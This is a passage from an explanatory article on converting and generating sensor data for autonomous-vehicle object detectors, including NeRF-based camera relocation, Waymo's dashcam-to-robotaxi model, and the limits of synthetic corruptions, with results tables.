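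The old dataset also limits which sensors can be simulated from it. Simulating a sensor that responds faster than the original frame rate requires interpolated frames, and video without depth information can't be converted into lidar data. VisionSIM can't directly simulate light scattering inside fog or rain either, so it can't yet produce some of the weather recordings that developers most often lack.

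### Rendering the scene from a new camera position

Moving a camera changes which objects block others from view, so developers can't simulate the move by stretching the old image. They need a 3D model of the scene, which they can build from video the car recorded as it drove past.

*Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, by researchers from Mercedes-Benz and two German universities, tested whether this helps. In CARLA, the team gave one vehicle two sets of six cameras, one placed as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras were 50 cm lower. Its front and rear cameras were 90 cm closer together, and its left and right cameras were 20 cm closer. Both sets recorded at the same time with the same lenses, so only the positions differed. The team used 700 scenes for training and 150 scenes from other virtual towns for testing.

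The team trained six detectors on each set-up and tested them on the other. The average mAP fell by 19.6 percentage points, from about 52 to 32, a relative loss of 38%. The two versions of BEVFormer lost 7.2 points on average, BEVDet 15.6 and DETR3D 18.0. PETR lost 32.7, and StreamPETR, which also uses earlier frames, lost 37.3.

BEVFormer uses a fixed grid on the ground around the car. It calculates where each grid point appears in the images from the known camera positions, then reads the images there and nearby. Moving a camera changes this calculation but not the grid. PETR adds 3D position information to the image features, which the researchers think made it fit the training cameras too closely.

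To convert the SUV recordings, the team trained a separate neural radiance field (NeRF) for each scene. A NeRF is a network that stores the colour and density of every point in a scene. The method models moving objects separately from the background, which requires labelled 3D boxes. Driving datasets usually have these. The team rendered the original views to check the rendering quality and then rendered the views from the subcompact's cameras. Training took about 1.5 hours per scene, or roughly 1,040 hours for all 700 training scenes. The table gives the detectors' mAP on the subcompact's original images.

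| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on converted SUV images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
| BEVFormer-S (single frame) | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |
| Average | 50.3 | 31.8 | 42.5 |

Training on the converted images recovered 10.7 of the 18.5 points lost in this direction, or 58%. The change of cameras had also increased the average position error by 0.34 metres, and the conversion reduced that increase to 0.09 metres. The team did not try converting subcompact recordings for an SUV.

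BEVDet gained almost nothing, apparently because it is so sensitive to flaws in the rendering that they cancelled out the benefit of the correct viewpoint. In a control experiment, the team trained the detectors on images rendered from the SUV's own camera positions and tested them on the original SUV images. BEVDet lost nearly 20 points even though no camera had moved, while the other detectors lost between 3.9 and 5.6.

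Choosing a robust detector mattered more than converting the data. BEVFormer scored 50.8 on the subcompact without any converted images, higher than DETR3D, PETR, StreamPETR or BEVDet scored with converted images. Part of that lead is not due to robustness, because BEVFormer was also the best detector before the cameras moved and received higher-resolution images than three of the other four.

A more serious limitation is that even the "original" images came from a simulator. Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, used real nuScenes recordings to measure how rendering affects detectors. They kept some real images out of the NeRF's training, rendered images to match them, and ran the same detectors on both. FCOS3D lost more than half of its mAP on the rendered images, while BEVFormer again degraded least. Fine-tuning with some rendered images raised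 mAP on rendered images by 74% for FCOS3D and 46% for PETR, but slightly lowered scores on real images.

These rendered views lay between recorded ones, which makes them easier to produce than views from a camera half a metre lower. The renderer also treated every moving object as rigid, so it could not accurately reproduce a pedestrian's moving legs. Lindström and colleagues left out night scenes and heavy rain because no neural renderer for driving data could handle lens flare or water spray at the time. Night and heavy rain are among the conditions for which developers most need extra data.

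### Turning dashcam video into a robotaxi's recordings

Dashcam videos on the internet show crashes and near misses that a robotaxi fleet may never record. But each comes from a single camera, and a robotaxi's software uses input from several cameras and a lidar. *Sensor2Sensor* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a Waymo model that takes a dashcam video and generates matching video for eight cameras around the car, along with a lidar scan for each frame.

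To train such a model directly, Waymo would have needed many drives recorded with both a dashcam and its own sensors. Instead, it rebuilt about 100,000 ten-second Waymo drives in 3D using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a collection of small, soft-edged blobs of colour. It then rendered each drive as a dashcam might have recorded it, varying the camera's height, angle, focal length and distortion to match real dashcams. This paired every artificial dashcam video with a real Waymo recording. Because the rendering flaws were all in the input and the target output was real sensor data, the model did not learn to reproduce the flaws.

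The model starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the dashcam image and its own previous output. A small mistake in one frame can therefore grow in later ones. The team reduced this problem by including some of the model's imperfect frames in its training, but the output can still drift in sequences longer than about 30 seconds.

The main test used 1,000 three-second sequences from a camera on the front-left bumper of Waymo's cars, for which real recordings were available. The team compared its model with an adapted version of X-Drive, an existing generator of images and lidar scans. Lower values are better.

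| Measure | What it compares | X-Drive | Sensor2Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | Overall statistics of generated and real images | 8.30 | 6.47 |
| LPIPS | Each generated image and its real partner | 0.345 | 0.316 |
| Chamfer distance | Positions of generated and real lidar points | 10.02 | 8.68 |

For actual dashcam footage, where no true recordings existed for comparison, 26 people ranked the results of Sensor2Sensor, a variant of it, and X-Drive. They chose Sensor2Sensor's images as the best in 83% of cases and its lidar scans in 68%.

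All of this measures realism. Wang and colleagues did not train a detector on the converted recordings, so their paper does not show whether doing so would improve one. They did run an existing vehicle detector on generated lidar scans and a segmentation network on generated images. They describe the results as comparable to those on real data, but give only examples and no scores.

The realism scores are still somewhat encouraging, because Lindström and colleagues found that FID and LPIPS were strong indicators of how differently detectors perform on real and rendered images. But an average over thousands of images would hardly change if the model erased one distant pedestrian. The model also has to invent everything outside the dashcam's view. If a lorry close behind prevented the driver from braking, the converted recording may show an empty road behind the car, and a test based on it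 would be too easy.

*NeuralSRender* (2026) did test the effect on training, though for a different conversion, from simulator images to realistic video. Detectors trained on the original CARLA images had an AP50 of 35.1 on real driving images. (AP50 is a form of average precision that accepts a box if it overlaps the true one by at least half.) Training on the converted video raised the score to 40.6. But when the generator was guided only by the depth of each point in the scene, the score fell to 30.9, lower than with the unconverted images. Conversion can therefore make training data worse, and a developer has to train and test a detector to find out whether it has.

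### Effects that nobody thought to include

Synthetic data from any of these methods contain only the effects that their makers thought of or that were present in the examples they gave a generator. A detector may learn to handle those effects and still fail on data from a real sensor.

Experiments on everyday photographs support this. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) trained copies of an image classifier, each on a few kinds of artificial damage. With some exceptions, each copy became robust only to the kinds it was trained on. Robustness to artificial damage also did not generally bring robustness to real changes in the data.

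*Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) examined classifiers trained entirely on generated images. Adding noise to the test images reduced the accuracy of one network trained on real photographs from 80.1% to 56.3%. The version trained on generated images fell from 42.9% to 5.1%. Real photographs contain unintended noise and blur, which the generated images lacked.

But incomplete synthetic data can still be useful, as the generated lens dirt was when combined with real images. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that, for testing, some selections of artificial damage predict real robustness much better than others. For street scenes, Agnihotri and colleagues found that a model's worst score across 15 kinds of damage predicted its performance in real bad conditions slightly better than its average score did.

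Developers can also answer the objection by measuring what their synthetic data lack, which takes far fewer real recordings than training. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the pedestrians in images with artificial mud. If it finds 42 of 50 pedestrians (84%) in images with real mud, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 92%, so there may be no gap. If it finds 336 of 400 (also 84%), the interval narrows to between 80% and 87%, which shows that the artificial mud was too easy. Each image has to show a different splash, and the developers can't use these images to train the detector or the generator. Labelling 400 images at 12 minutes each takes 80 hours.

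The dirty-lens study supports this answer, because testing on 2,000 real images showed that generated dirt failed on its own but was useful as a supplement. Jungerman and colleagues likewise used real captures to find errors that remained in their simulated sensors. The Mercedes-Benz study lacks such a check. It would require recording with both sets of cameras on the same real car, then comparing the converted images from one set with the real images from the other.

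However, a real test set can measure only the effects it contains. If the engineers who simulated mud and droplets also stage the real test, they will probably use mud and droplets again, and neither dataset will include the film of road salt they forgot. Random clips from ordinary winter driving are more likely to include it.
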